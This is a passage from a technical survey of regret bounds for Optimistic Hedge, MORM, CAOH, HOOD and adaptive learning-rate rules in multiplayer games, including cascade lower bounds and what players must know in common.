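Ha first reduced its regret from order log⁴ T to order log T. For some constants c₀, c₁ and C, and every η up to c₀/√n,

Rᵢ(T) ≤ ln d/η + C + CηT exp(−c₁/(√n η)).

The last term replaces the ηT/8 in Hedge's regret bound. It grows with T, but at an exponentially small rate when η is small. Setting η to a suitable multiple of 1/(√n ln(T + 2)) keeps this term bounded, so regret is of order √n ln d ln T.

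The proof again studies high-order differences of the losses. Ha shows that, after suitable weighting, the difference of order k is at most C(K√n η)ᵏ k! for some constant K. The power shrinks with k while the factorial grows, so the bound is smallest at order about 1/(√n η), where the difference is exponentially small. Dagan and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that approximates the losses by polynomials over short windows of time. It gives an explicit learning rate of 1/(8,704√n ln T) and a regret of about 8,704√n ln d ln T.

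These bounds still require the horizon. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, removed it by proving that there are numbers η* and C*, which depend only on the numbers of players and actions, such that

Rᵢ(T) ≤ ln d/η + C*η for every T and every η up to η*.

Ha replaces the estimate of high-order differences with an exact equation, which leaves no remainder to accumulate with T. Ha writes Optimistic Hedge as a smooth map from one round's state to the next, so each order of differences becomes a function of the state. A 1967 theorem by Frisch implies that, from some order on, each difference is a combination of lower-order ones. The coefficients in these combinations are small when η is small.

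Frisch's theorem does not give the order at which this happens, so the proof gives no values for η* and C*. Players therefore cannot use the proof to choose a learning rate, and it does not show how regret depends on the size of the game.

#### A constant for two players

Dagan and colleagues answered this question in November 2026, and the answer depends on the number of players. In a two-player game, if η is at most c/d for a certain constant c, each player's regret is at most

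ln d/η + η for every T.

Choosing η = c/d gives a regret of order d ln d.

The proof uses the feedback between the players' strategies and losses. Each player's losses change only when the other player changes strategy. How player 2's strategy changes depends on player 2's losses, and player 1 changes strategy only when some actions have lower losses than others. Dagan and colleagues first suppose that player 2's losses stay constant for a window of W rounds, where W is a large multiple of d. Player 2's weights are then exponential functions of time, and player 1's losses are ratios of sums of d exponentials. An inequality of Borwein and Erdélyi limits how fast such a sum can change relative to its size. Over the window, the squared changes are at most of order d²/W² times the squared values, so player 1's forecasts are accurate.

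Player 2's losses do change, but because of the loop, the resulting error is a small multiple of the variation in player 1's losses when η is of order 1/d. This step fails with a third player, because players 2 and 3 can keep causing each other to change strategy even if player 1 keeps the same strategy.

### How a cascade of oscillations defeats Optimistic Hedge

The failure with three players is real. Dagan and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently large d and every learning rate up to some constant, there is a three-player game in which one player's regret eventually reaches at least

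2^(d/8) ln d/(C₀d) − 1,

where C₀ is a constant. With n ≥ 3 players, the regret can be exponential in nd. At very low learning rates, the slow start alone causes this much regret. At any η above about C₀d · 2^(−d/8), the game can make regret grow in proportion to T. This includes η = c/d, the rate that guarantees constant regret with two players.

The player who suffers is player 3, an observer whose losses depend only on player 1's action. Suppose the observer has two actions, and the advantage of the first over the second cycles through α, 0, −α, 0 over successive rounds. Optimistic Hedge favours the first action according to the sum of its past advantages, with the last one counted twice. Call this sum the score.

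| Round in the cycle | Advantage of the first action | Score of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2α |
| 3 | −α | α |
| 4 | 0 | −α |

The observer mixes evenly in round 1, when the first action is better, and favours that action in round 3, when it is worse. Each fixed action breaks even over the four-round cycle, but the observer loses about ηα²/4 more than either.

Slower oscillations have the opposite effect. For small oscillations with a period of P rounds, regret changes at a rate proportional to 1/2 − cos(2π/P), so it falls when the period is longer than six rounds and rises when it is shorter. Under plain Hedge, the corresponding value is 1/2 for every period, so the forecast has no benefit at a period of four.

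It is hard to make players 1 and 2 oscillate this fast. With a small η, their probabilities barely change in a round, so an oscillation they produce directly has a period of at least order 1/η. Dagan and colleagues therefore divide the players' actions into blocks of eight. The first block oscillates slowly by itself, and each later block responds to the one before it and oscillates twice as fast. After about log₂(1/η) blocks, the period has fallen to four rounds, and the last block determines the observer's losses.

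Each block doubles the frequency by adding up the probabilities of opposite actions. Picture the eight actions as the corners and edge midpoints of a square, with a pointer rotating around the centre. An action's probability rises as the pointer turns towards it and falls as it turns away. If the pointer has a small length h and is at angle θ to one action, the weights of that action and the one opposite are exp(h cos θ) and exp(−h cos θ). Their sum is approximately

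2 + (h²/2)(1 + cos 2θ),

which completes two cycles for every turn of the pointer. The losses in the next block depend on such sums, so its own pointer turns twice as fast.

Having d actions allows about d/8 blocks, so the cascade can start at a period of about 2^(d/8) and reach a period of four. This is why only an exponentially small learning rate avoids the cascade. With n players, each pair continues the cascade where the previous pair left off, for about nd/16 blocks in total.

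The games are highly artificial. Their losses depend on the learning rate, and Dagan and colleagues adjust these losses so that players who start by playing every action with equal probability approach the cycle exactly. For ten actions, 2^(d/8) is only 2.4, so the theorem is significant only in large games. Regret must also grow slowly when η is small, because Ha's logarithmic result implies that at a fixed rate it can increase by at most about Cη exp(−c₁/(√n η)) per round. For any realistic horizon, the logarithmic bound may therefore be more informative than the constant one.

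### A learning rate that shrinks when regret is large

The cascade requires players to keep their learning rates fixed. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, November 30, 2026) keeps the Optimistic Hedge update but lets each player's learning rate vary. Ha and Luo found the rule, which they call CAOH, in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also produced the first proof of its regret bound.

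The rule uses a smoothed version of regret called soft regret, R̂ᵗ. This is the player's total expected loss after t rounds minus the soft minimum of the actions' total losses, the same quantity that appeared in the analysis of falling learning rates. Soft regret is never larger than ordinary regret, and it is smaller by at most ln d divided by the current learning rate. With Λ = 16(1 + ln d), the next learning rate is

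ηₜ₊₁ = 1/√((128√n)² + (R̂ᵗ/Λ)²).

The learning rate is highest, at 1/(128√n), when soft regret is zero. It falls as soft regret moves away from zero in either direction, and rises again if soft regret moves back towards zero. In self-play, soft regret can become very negative but not very positive, so in practice the rule mainly slows players who are far ahead. Cautious optimism follows the same principle, but finds the learning rate by solving an optimisation problem in every round.

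For two players with ten actions each, the highest learning rate is about 0.0055. The rate halves only when the magnitude of soft regret reaches about 16,600, which takes at least that many rounds. In shorter games, CAOH is almost the same as Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate.

The proof uses the slowdown to bound the normalised regret, which is the soft regret multiplied by the new learning rate ηₜ₊₁. The formula for ηₜ₊₁ keeps this product between −Λ and Λ, however far ahead the player is.

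1. A version of the variation inequality bounds the normalised regret by 3/2 times the player's total forecast error minus 1/2 times a measure of the player's movement.
2. Since the normalised regret is above −Λ, total movement is at most 2Λ plus three times the forecast error.
3. In self-play, the players' movement in turn limits their forecast errors. With a highest rate of 1/(128√n), the two bounds together limit each player's total forecast error to Λ/4.
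4. By step 1, the normalised regret is then at most 3Λ/8. This limits ordinary regret to (7/8) · 128√n · Λ, or 1,792√n (1 + ln d).

Ha and Luo round this up and state the theorem as

Rᵢ(T) ≤ 5,120√n ln d for every T.

The dependence on n and d matches MORM's up to constants. The improvement over Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate is exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the number of actions.

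Soft regret is essential because a learning rate based on ordinary regret could create a feedback loop. Bad actions keep a small probability, which adds to the player's regret. The higher regret lowers the learning rate, so the bad actions keep their probability for longer. Ha and Luo construct a two-player game with four actions per player in which this variant's regret grows in proportion to T, whatever its maximum learning rate. Soft regret avoids the problem because it compares the player with a strategy that also gives bad actions a small probability.

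CAOH has one advantage over MORM in very large games. When an action is a complete plan, such as a route of many roads, the number of actions can be exponential in the size of the problem. If a plan's loss is the sum of its parts' losses, its exponential weight is a product with one factor per part, so a player can often compute the probabilities without listing every plan. MORM's weights do not factor this way, and it is unclear whether MORM can run efficiently on such games.

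### When the constant bounds beat Hedge's

Constant regret is eventually better than regret of order √T, but the constants are large. The next table gives the bounds for two players with ten actions each and losses in [0,1]. The last column shows how many rounds pass before each bound falls below √(T ln d/2), the bound for Hedge tuned to a known horizon.

| Rule | Regret bound | n = 2, d = 10 | Rounds before it beats Hedge's bound |
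|---|---|---|---|
| MORM | 96√n (2 + ln d) | 584 | 296,000 |
| CAOH | 5,120√n ln d | 16,700 | 240 million |
| HOOD | 22.5(n + 1)³(16 + 4 ln d + ln² d) | 18,500 | 300 million |
| Optimistic Hedge tuned to T | 8,704√n ln d ln T | 28,300 ln T | 500 billion |
| ECHO-OFTRL | 2¹¹² n²¹ (1 + ln(d + 1))⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁴² | 2 × 10⁸⁴ |

To guarantee an error of 0.01, MORM needs about 58,400 rounds and Hedge 11,513. For an error of 0.001, MORM needs 584,000 and Hedge 1.15 million. The two bounds are equal at an error of about 0.002, so MORM's guarantee is useful only to players who want a smaller error. If the players do not know the horizon, it is fairer to compare MORM with Hedge using a falling rate. MORM's bound is then the lower of the two after about 148,000 rounds.

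The number of actions hardly affects when MORM's bound becomes smaller than Hedge's. For two players, this happens after about 295,000 to 425,000 rounds for anything from 2 to 1,000 actions. But the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of players, reaching about 1.5 million for ten players with ten actions each. CAOH's figure depends partly on rounding in the last step of Ha and Luo's proof. Without that step, its bound would be about 8,400 and would become smaller than Hedge's after about 61 million rounds.

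These figures compare proven bounds, and players' actual regret can be much lower, as a simple game shows. Suppose each player has one action that never loses and nine that always lose 1, whatever the other player does. In the long run, the regret is about 190 under MORM and 416 under CAOH, compared with proven bounds of 584 and 16,700. Hedge tuned to the horizon has a regret of about 0.54√T, so MORM has lower regret after roughly 120,000 rounds and CAOH after roughly 600,000. Hedge with a falling rate again does best, with a regret of 1.8. MORM and CAOH both start slowly so that other players can predict them, which doesn't help in this game because neither player's losses depend on the other's actions.

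Ha and Luo also ran simulations of CAOH and Optimistic Hedge. In their games, two main players choose between two actions, much as in the two-bin game, except that sharing one bin causes half as much loss as sharing the other. Under Optimistic Hedge with η = 4, both players keep switching between putting too much and too little probability on the bin with the larger loss. Additional players act as timers by choosing between "wait" and "safe". Once all of them choose "safe", the two main players' losses no longer depend on what they do, and their regret stops growing. A timer incurs a loss for waiting only if every other timer has chosen "safe", which is rare at first when there are many timers. The period in which regret grows therefore lasts exponentially longer as timers are added. A second version with nine players lengthens this period by giving one of them more actions.

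Under Optimistic Hedge, the largest regret levelled off at values that grew exponentially with the number of players in the first version and the number of actions in the second. CAOH's regret stayed much lower, whether its highest rate was 1/(128√n) or 4. The result at 4 indicates that the adjustment itself helps, not only a lower rate. But the games were built to make Optimistic Hedge oscillate, and a fixed rate of 4 is hundreds of times higher than the rates in the theorems, so the simulations illustrate the worst case and do not show which rule is better in ordinary games.

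### What all the constant bounds assume

Every constant bound in this section assumes that all players use the same rule in a game that never changes. The proofs balance one player's forecast errors against changes in the other players' strategies, so they do not cover a game in which one player uses MORM and another uses CAOH. If an opponent behaves arbitrarily, regret can again be of order √T, and some of the rules include safeguards to keep it from exceeding that order.

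Players must also see the exact expected loss of every action against the others' current mixed strategies. Abbadi and colleagues note that without such feedback, known lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. If a player sees only the actions that others chose, the losses vary from round to round even when nobody changes strategy, so the last loss vector predicts the next one poorly.

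The 1/T rate also applies only to σ̄. For two players with ten actions each, the sampling term for the record of actual play is about 0.006 after 296,000 rounds, at 95% confidence. This is three times MORM's bound on the error of σ̄ after the same number of rounds.

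## What each player must know and what all must know alike

A statement such as "the players know T" can mean three things. With private bounds, each player has a limit that holds for their own case, and the limits may differ. With a shared bound, all players use the same number. With common knowledge, they also all know that number, know that they all know it, and so on without end.

Suppose an organiser tells each of two players separately that the game will last 10,000 rounds. Both know the same bound, but neither knows what the other heard. If the organiser had told them together, the bound would be common knowledge. Two Hedge players who set their learning rates for 10,000 rounds choose the same mixed strategies in either case, so σ̄ is the same. The theorem linking regret to CCEs depends only on what players do, so their beliefs about each other matter only if those beliefs change how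 they play.

### Private bounds are enough for Hedge

Hedge's regret bound holds against every sequence of losses, so it holds whatever the other players' learning rates are. If player i has dᵢ actions and uses learning rate ηᵢ, then σ̄ is an ε-CCE with

ε ≤ maxᵢ (ln dᵢ/(ηᵢT) + ηᵢ/8).

Each term inside the maximum depends on only one player. A player's private bound on the horizon doesn't have to be correct, because the formula holds at every learning rate.

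For example, two players with ten actions each might play 10,000 rounds, with player 1 setting its learning rate for 1,000 rounds (η₁ ≈ 0.136) and player 2 for 100,000 (η₂ ≈ 0.0136). Player 1's regret bound is the sum of about 17 for the slow start and 170 for overreaction. Player 2's is the sum of about 170 for the slow start and 17 for overreaction. Both bounds are therefore about 187, or 1.74 times the 107 that correct tuning would guarantee. Although the players' estimates of the horizon differ by a factor of 100, the joint error is at most about 0.019, compared with 0.011 under correct tuning.

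Private loss bounds work in the same way, and forcing players to share one can loosen a player's regret bound. Suppose player 1 knows that their best action will lose at most 100, and player 2 knows only that theirs will lose at most 1,000. If each player tunes their learning rate to their own loss bound, the regret bounds are about 24 and 70. If both tune to 1,000, player 1's regret bound rises to about 40 and player 2's stays at 70. The bound on the joint error is 0.0070 either way, because it depends on the larger regret bound, which is player 2's.

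Players also don't need to know the range of each other's losses. Abbadi and colleagues point out that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant multiplies that player's regret by the same constant. A player whose losses run from 0 to 100 can therefore divide them by 100 before running the algorithm.

### Announcing one stopping time and one error

Someone who wants to name a single ε in advance needs more information. In the example with unequal horizons, the guarantees change with the number of rounds as follows:

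| Rounds played | Player 1, tuned for 1,000 | Player 2, tuned for 100,000 | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.0034 | 0.017 |

Player 1 correctly expects an average regret of at most 0.034 after 1,000 rounds, but cannot conclude that σ̄ is a 0.034-CCE, because player 2 has barely started to learn. To state a joint error, someone must know every player's learning rate and number of actions. That person could be an outside analyst, and the players need not know the result.

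The players must also average over the same rounds, because σ̄ pairs their strategies round by round. One player's first 1,000 rounds cannot be combined with another's first 100,000. The losses need a common scale too, because a possible gain of 0.5 is negligible for a player whose losses run from 0 to 100 but large for one whose losses run from 0 to 1.

A falling learning rate removes most of this need for coordination. If both players use ηₜ = 2√(ln d/t), anyone who knows that neither player has more than ten actions can bound the error by 0.048, 0.015 and 0.0048 at the three horizons in the table. Each bound is lower than the joint error under the two fixed rates, although each player's fixed rate gave that player a better guarantee at the horizon it was tuned for.

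### Why other players' learning rates matter under optimism

Optimistic rules get their low regret from the fact that opponents change strategy slowly. One player's guarantee then depends on everyone else's learning rate. Under Optimistic Hedge, player j moves less than ηⱼ of their probability per round, and the simplest of the fast bounds becomes

Rᵢ(T) ≤ ln d/ηᵢ + ηᵢ + ηᵢT (Σ_{j≠i} ηⱼ)².

With two players, ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, a common rate of 0.1 gives both players a bound of about 33. If player 2 alone raises their rate to 0.5, player 1's bound rises to about 273, while player 2's rises only to about 55. Under plain Hedge, one player's choice of rate could not weaken another's guarantee like this.

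Proofs usually fix a common η because it makes the players' inequalities easy to add up. The argument that bounds the sum of regrets, however, works with different rates. In that argument, player j's movement earns a credit of (1/ηⱼ)(mⱼᵗ)² and costs each opponent i at most ηᵢ(n − 1)(mⱼᵗ)². The credits cover the costs if, for every player j,

(n − 1) ηⱼ Σ_{i≠j} ηᵢ ≤ 1.

A common cap of 1/(n − 1) on the learning rates is therefore enough, even if the rates differ. With two players, the condition is η₁η₂ ≤ 1.

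In a two-player zero-sum game with ten actions each, suppose player 1 uses a rate of 0.1 and player 2 a rate of 0.5. The sum of the regrets is at most

10 ln d + 2 ln d + 0.6 − 9.5 Σₜ(m₁ᵗ)² − 1.9 Σₜ(m₂ᵗ)².

The sum of the players' regrets cannot be negative in a zero-sum game, so player 1's squared movements add up to at most about 3.0 and player 2's to at most 14.9. The separate inequalities then limit player 1's regret to about 24.6 and player 2's to about 6.6, for any number of rounds. With a common rate of 0.5, both bounds would be about 8.5. The mismatched rates increase the constant in the error bound, but the error still falls as 1/T.

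The stronger results for general games assume that all players use the same settings. Liu and colleagues list a "common learning rate" as a requirement of ECHO-OFTRL. Dagan and colleagues write that Optimistic Hedge needs no coordination "beyond a shared learning rate". HOOD's theorem allows any rate up to 1/(30(n + 1)³) for losses in [0,1], as long as all players use the same one. Its proof adds up all players' forecast errors and uses the total to bound each player's regret. If one player underestimates the range of their own losses by a factor of ten, they in effect learn ten times too fast, and the theorem may no longer apply to any player.

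Agreeing on a learning rate isn't sufficient either. In the three-player cascade from the previous section, all players use the same rate, but one player's regret still grows in proportion to T.

#### Sharing the size of the game

The recent rules use the number of players n and the largest number of actions d instead of the horizon. Soleymani and Piliouras call the limit on d a "public bound" and let each player use it along with their own observations. MORM is still uncoupled because n and d contain no information about the other players' payoffs.

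A Hedge player with three actions tunes its learning rate for d = 3, however many actions the other players have. In MORM, all players must use the largest d, so if another player has 1,000 actions, the player with three must also use d = 1,000. This raises the parameter c = 2 + ln d in the weight formula from 3.1 to 8.9.

Players can safely overestimate the number of players, n, if they all use the same estimate. Adding idle players with only one action changes nobody's losses, so two players can run MORM as if there were eight. If the two have ten actions each, this doubles their regret bound from 584 to about 1,170. But the theorem does not cover a game in which one player sets n = 2 and the other sets n = 8.

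Players can protect themselves in case the others do not follow the rule. Soleymani and Piliouras let each player track the potential Ψ from MORM's proof, which has a known limit when everyone follows the rule. If Ψ exceeds that limit, the player lowers their own learning rate. This never happens in self-play, so the safeguard costs nothing there. Against arbitrary opponents, it guarantees a regret of at most

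96√n (2 + ln d) + 21√(T(2 + ln d)).

With n = 2 and d = 10, this brings average regret down to 0.01 after about 19 million rounds, compared with 11,513 for Hedge. As a safeguard, HOOD switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm once regret exceeds its self-play bound.

### What each rule takes as input

The table lists what a player must supply to get the guarantees in earlier sections. "Own" means the player's own number of actions, and "largest" means an upper bound on every player's number of actions.

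| Rule | T | B | Loss range | n | d | Common η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge tuned to the horizon | yes | no | yes | no | own | no |
| Hedge tuned to a loss bound | no | yes | yes | no | own | no |
| Hedge with a falling rate | no | no | yes | no | own | no |
| Regret matching | no | no | no | no | no | no learning rate |
| Optimistic Hedge, logarithmic regret | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
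| Optimistic Hedge, two players, constant regret | no | no | yes | must be 2 | largest | yes |
| HOOD | no | no | yes | yes | largest | yes |
| MORM | no | no | yes | yes | largest | yes |
| CAOH | no | no | yes | yes | largest | common cap only |

The horizon and the loss bound concern future play, while n and d are fixed before play starts. A player can often find n and d in the rules of the game, although a seller on a large platform may not know how many others are learning. None of the table's entries requires common knowledge. Where the table lists η as common, the theorem assumes only that all players use the same value.

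### A shared learning rate that is too high

Hsieh and colleagues give an example in which two players agree on a learning rate and both are wrong. Player 1 chooses a number θ and player 2 chooses a number φ, each between −4 and 8. Player 1's loss is θφ and player 2's is −θφ. Because the product is linear in each number, choosing a number is equivalent to mixing between −4 and 8. In the only Nash equilibrium, both numbers are 0, which means each player plays 8 a third of the time.

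Both players use past extra-gradient, a relative of Optimistic Hedge that adjusts the number directly instead of through exponential weights. Away from the ends of the range, the update is

θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − η(2φᵗ − φᵗ⁻¹),

φᵗ⁺¹ = φᵗ + η(2θᵗ − θᵗ⁻¹).

The critical learning rate follows in three steps.

1. Write the two numbers as one complex number, z = θ + iφ. The updates then combine into zᵗ⁺¹ = zᵗ + iη(2zᵗ − zᵗ⁻¹).
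2. A solution that multiplies z by the same factor μ in every round must satisfy μ² = μ + iη(2μ − 1). For η above 1/2, the larger of the two solutions is μ = 1/2 + i(η + √(η² − 1/4)).
3. The size of μ is the factor by which the distance from equilibrium changes per round in the long run. It equals 1 at η = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

The distance shrinks by about 7% per round at η = 0.55 and grows by about 29% per round at η = 0.7. At the critical rate, play turns 60 degrees per round and completes a circle in six rounds, the same period at which small oscillations start to raise regret under Optimistic Hedge.

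When Hsieh and colleagues ran the example at η = 0.7, the limits of the range stopped the numbers from growing forever, but the players' average numbers settled on a point other than the equilibrium, and regret kept growing in proportion to T. Hsieh and colleagues warn that such failures are hard to detect because the average looks stable.

If both players start at 8, for example, they approach a six-round cycle in which θ averages 0 and φ averages about 0.48. Player 1's regret then grows by about 1.57 per round and player 2's by about 0.36. The product θφ can range from −32 to 64, so rescaling losses to [0,1] divides these figures by 96. The error of σ̄ therefore levels off at about 0.016. Hedge with a falling rate guarantees a smaller error after about 2,600 rounds and continues to improve.

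The players could have avoided this without using equal rates. If their rates are η₁ and η₂, measuring θ in units of √η₁ and φ in units of √η₂ turns the updates into the ones above, with √(η₁η₂) in place of η. Play therefore converges from nearby starting points if η₁η₂ is below 1/3. A rate of 0.7 is safe for player 1 if player 2 uses 0.4, but not if player 2 uses 0.6. Doubling the stakes would lower the limit on the product to 1/12. To check this condition, player 1 must know player 2's learning rate and how strongly player 2 responds to θ.

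### Setting the learning rate from one's own feedback

Hsieh and colleagues solve this problem by letting each player adjust their own learning rate to the changes they see in their own losses. In the notation used here, the version for finite games is Optimistic Hedge with

ηᵢᵗ = 1/√(τᵢ + (Δᵢ¹)² + … + (Δᵢᵗ⁻¹)²),

where Δᵢˢ is the largest change in any entry of player i's loss vector between rounds s − 1 and s. Each player can choose any positive number for τᵢ. The rule uses neither the horizon nor the range of the losses, the number of players or anyone else's learning rate.

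With τᵢ = 1, a player whose losses change by 1 in every round has a learning rate of about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, which protects against arbitrary opponents. If the losses change by 0.1 per round, the rate is about 0.1 after the same number of rounds. If the changes die out and their squares add up to 3, the rate settles at 0.5.

#### Why the rates need not match

Let Sᵢ be the sum of the squared changes in player i's losses. The slow-start term in player i's regret bound is proportional to 1/ηᵢ, which grows as √Sᵢ. The forecast-error term also grows only as √Sᵢ, because the learning rate falls as the errors accumulate.

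The credits for movement grow faster. No player's rate ever exceeds 1/√τᵢ, so the credits are at least proportional to the players' total squared movement. As in the earlier argument, this movement limits the sum of all the Sᵢ. Up to a constant, the sum of the regrets is therefore at most a sum of terms of the form

p√Sᵢ − qSᵢ,

for some positive p and q. Such a term never exceeds p²/(4q), however large Sᵢ becomes. The sum of the regrets thus stays below a constant in every finite game, even if the players start with very different rates. With fixed rates, the players would first have had to make sure that the rates were low enough for n players.

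#### What the rule guarantees

If only one player uses the rule, that player has regret of order √T against arbitrary opponents. If the opponents' strategies converge, the player's strategy approaches a best response to them.

When both players of a zero-sum game use the rule, the sum of their regrets cannot be negative. This keeps S₁ and S₂ bounded, so each learning rate settles at a positive value suited to the game and each player's regret stays below a constant. The error of σ̄ then falls as 1/T. The players' current strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium, which the CCE theorem alone does not guarantee. Hsieh and colleagues prove both results for the wider class of variationally stable games, although convergence in some of them requires a different version of the rule.

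In tests, play converged in a random zero-sum game with ten actions per player, even though one player used the exponential version of the method and the other used a version based on ordinary squared distance. Play also converged in an auction of six resources among 20 bidders.

In general games, the guarantee for σ̄ is weaker. For versions such as the one based on squared distance, Hsieh and colleagues prove that either the players' strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria and every player's regret stays bounded, or the sum of the regrets falls to minus infinity.

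The latter happened in their simulation of a matching-pennies game with three players. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to do the opposite of player 1. The players kept oscillating, and their individual regrets went to minus infinity, so σ̄ satisfied the CCE conditions strictly. But one player may have large positive regret even when the sum of all players' regrets is very negative, and then the error of σ̄ is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√T. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether their rule does better in all finite games, although their experiments suggested that it might.

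Tsuchiya and colleagues also set each player's learning rate from the changes in that player's own losses, and obtain fast convergence in zero-sum games without requiring the players to know the range of the losses.

Ha and Luo contrast CAOH with adaptive rates of this kind, which follow a possibly loose upper bound on regret. CAOH follows the player's soft regret itself, and its constant regret bound holds in every finite game. But each player must again supply n, the largest d and the range of their losses, and all must start with the same learning rate.

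## Arguments for and against assuming a commonly known bound

Most of the guarantees above require players to know a horizon T, a loss bound B, a range of losses or the size of the game in advance. Whether we can reasonably assume that they all know the same value depends mainly on who the players are and what they want.

### Arguments for the assumption

#### One designer runs all the players

Sometimes the players are parts of one program that computes an equilibrium. Its designer decides how many rounds to simulate and sets every learning rate, so all players can use the same T, which is certain to be correct.

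The premises are true, but the designer hardly needs the conclusion. The error of σ̄ equals the largest average regret, so a designer who sees every player's losses can compute it after each round and stop as soon as it is small enough. Suppose each player has ten actions, one with a loss of 0 in every round and nine with a loss of 1. Under Hedge with a falling learning rate, the error reaches 0.01 after about 180 rounds. With a fixed rate tuned to the 11,513 rounds that the worst-case guarantee requires, reaching the same error takes about 5,800 rounds.

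#### The rules of the game reveal the range of losses

A known range is not an extra assumption when players know the rules of the game, because they can work out the best and worst outcomes and rescale their losses to [0,1]. For example, an auction house publishes its bidding limits, and a platform publishes its fees. Players also often need such a bound to run the algorithm. In Hartline's version of Hedge, the update divides every payoff by the largest possible payoff.

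But published rules rarely determine the full range of payoffs. A cap of 20 on bids limits what a bidder can pay, but the gain from winning depends on the bidder's private value for the item. The bidder can still learn, since each player needs to know only their own range. The argument fails for players who discover their payoffs by playing, such as a driver who has never crashed.

#### A loose bound is good enough

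Misjudging T by a factor of four raises Hedge's regret bound by only 25%. Players who are unsure of a number can usually use a safe overestimate instead, so they need to agree only on a rough upper limit, which is much easier than agreeing on the true value.

How much a safely high limit weakens the regret guarantee depends on the learning rule. If two players with ten actions each run MORM as if they had a million, their regret bound rises by a factor of 3.7. Running MORM as if there were eight players only doubles the bound, but the same overestimate multiplies HOOD's bound by 27. Overestimating T weakens the guarantee only slightly in a long game but leaves almost no guarantee if play stops early. A loss bound above about T/4 is no better than using the horizon.

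#### A common bound gives one error and one end date

Announcing in advance that no player will be able to gain more than ε requires knowing when play ends and how every player learns. If all players use the same rule and the same T, any of them can calculate ε.

A falling learning rate achieves nearly the same without an end date. Its error bound of √(ln d/T) holds for every T at once, so the players can decide later which date matters to them. A public end date also has the disadvantage that strategic players can plan for it.

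### Arguments against the assumption

#### Independent players do not have the information

In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules. Under such a rule, as Abbadi and colleagues describe it, a player's adjustments may depend on that player's own payoffs, and through these on what the others do, but not on the others' payoff functions. Drivers and sellers who don't know the others' payoffs also often don't know how many other players there are or how long they will stay. A theory that gives them all a common bound at the start assumes part of the coordination it was supposed to explain.

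A shared T, n or d is formally allowed, since none of them reveals anyone's payoffs. A public learning rate is more doubtful. In the previous section's example, where two players choose θ and φ, the highest safe common rate was 1/√3, and doubling the stakes would halve it. Players who all know the right rate therefore know something about each other's payoffs. Hsieh and colleagues object that such tuning requires a degree of coordination and global knowledge that is often impractical. Monnot and Piliouras's construction goes further, since its players follow an agreed list of moves instead of learning.

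#### A loss bound presupposes how the others will play

As the two-bin game showed, the total loss of a player's best action, L*, depends on how every player learns. To justify a value of B, a player would have to predict the outcome of the learning process that B is meant to tune, so players cannot all know B before play starts.

Players can sometimes escape this circle by using their own loss table. Let v be the lowest expected loss that a player can guarantee with some mixed strategy, whatever the others do. Over T rounds, the best single action does at least as well as any fixed mixture, so

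L* ≤ vT.

At the crossing, for example, stopping always gives a loss of 1/6, so L* is at most 1,667 after 10,000 rounds. Using this bound to set the learning rate lowers the driver's regret guarantee from 59 to 49. The driver doesn't need to predict the others' behaviour or agree on anything with them. But the method helps only when v is below about 1/4, which cannot be true for both players of a zero-sum game.

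#### Adaptive rules make the assumption unnecessary

A falling learning rate removes the need to know T and increases the regret bound by a factor of √2. AdaHedge removes the need to know the range, with almost no further increase in the bound. Since players can easily do without both quantities, there is no reason to assume they know them.

This argument holds for convergence at rate 1/√T, but only partly for convergence at rate 1/T. Players can use MORM, HOOD and CAOH without knowing the horizon, but they must know the number of players, the largest number of actions and the range of losses. The adaptive rule of Hsieh and colleagues requires none of these, but its constant bound on each player's regret applies only to zero-sum and other variationally stable games.

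#### Other players may not follow the rule

The fast guarantees hold when every player uses the same rule, but independent players cannot force each other to do so. A player who chooses a learning rate for self-play may therefore have no protection if the others use a different rule. Hsieh and colleagues point out that under optimistic mirror descent with a fixed learning rate, regret may grow in proportion to T if the others turn hostile, for example as part of a "grim trigger" strategy, which punishes a single departure forever. In their comparison of algorithms, Soleymani and Piliouras list no guarantee against arbitrary opponents for ECHO-OFTRL or clairvoyant weights.

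The designers of HOOD and MORM answer this objection with safeguards that act only when something has gone wrong.

HOOD's safeguard is a permanent switch to another algorithm. The player compares their own regret with K, HOOD's regret bound for self-play.

1. As long as regret is at most K, the player keeps using HOOD.
2. In the first round in which regret exceeds K, it is at most K + 1, because one round adds at most 1.
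3. From the next round on, the player runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm from a fresh start. If this is Hedge with a falling rate, the remaining rounds add at most √(T ln d).

Regret is therefore at most K + 1 + √(T ln d) against any opponents. In self-play no player ever switches, because everyone follows HOOD until the first switch, and the theorem guarantees that each player's regret stays at or below K while they do.

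MORM's safeguard changes only the learning rate. After each round, the player computes Ψ, the potential from MORM's proof. In self-play, Ψ never exceeds 4c, where c = 2 + ln d. If Ψ exceeds 4c by δ, the player divides the learning rate by 1 + δ/c.

1. Ψ is a convex function of the regrets multiplied by η, and it is below 3c when they are all zero. Lowering η moves them towards zero, and dividing by 1 + δ/c is enough to bring Ψ back to 4c or less.
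2. One round can raise Ψ by at most 24η², so δ is small. It follows that 1/η², which starts at 1,024n, grows by at most 49/c per round.
3. As long as Ψ is at most 4c, regret is at most 3c/η. Hence

R(T) ≤ 3c √(1,024n + 49T/c).

For two players with ten actions each, the learning rate starts at 0.022. An opponent can lower it by at most 0.3% in one round, and cannot bring it below 0.0029 within 10,000 rounds. The player keeps the full record of past losses, whereas a HOOD player who switches restarts without one.

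Which safeguard is better depends on the length of the game. In the same example, K is about 18,500, so a HOOD player cannot switch in the first K rounds, whatever the opponent does. MORM has the smaller regret bound until about round 194,000. After that, HOOD's is smaller because the algorithm it switches to has a smaller constant in front of √T.

Neither safeguard can be undone, so HOOD never resumes and MORM's learning rate never rises again. Players who update on sampled actions instead of exact expected losses might trigger either safeguard by chance, even when everyone follows the rule.

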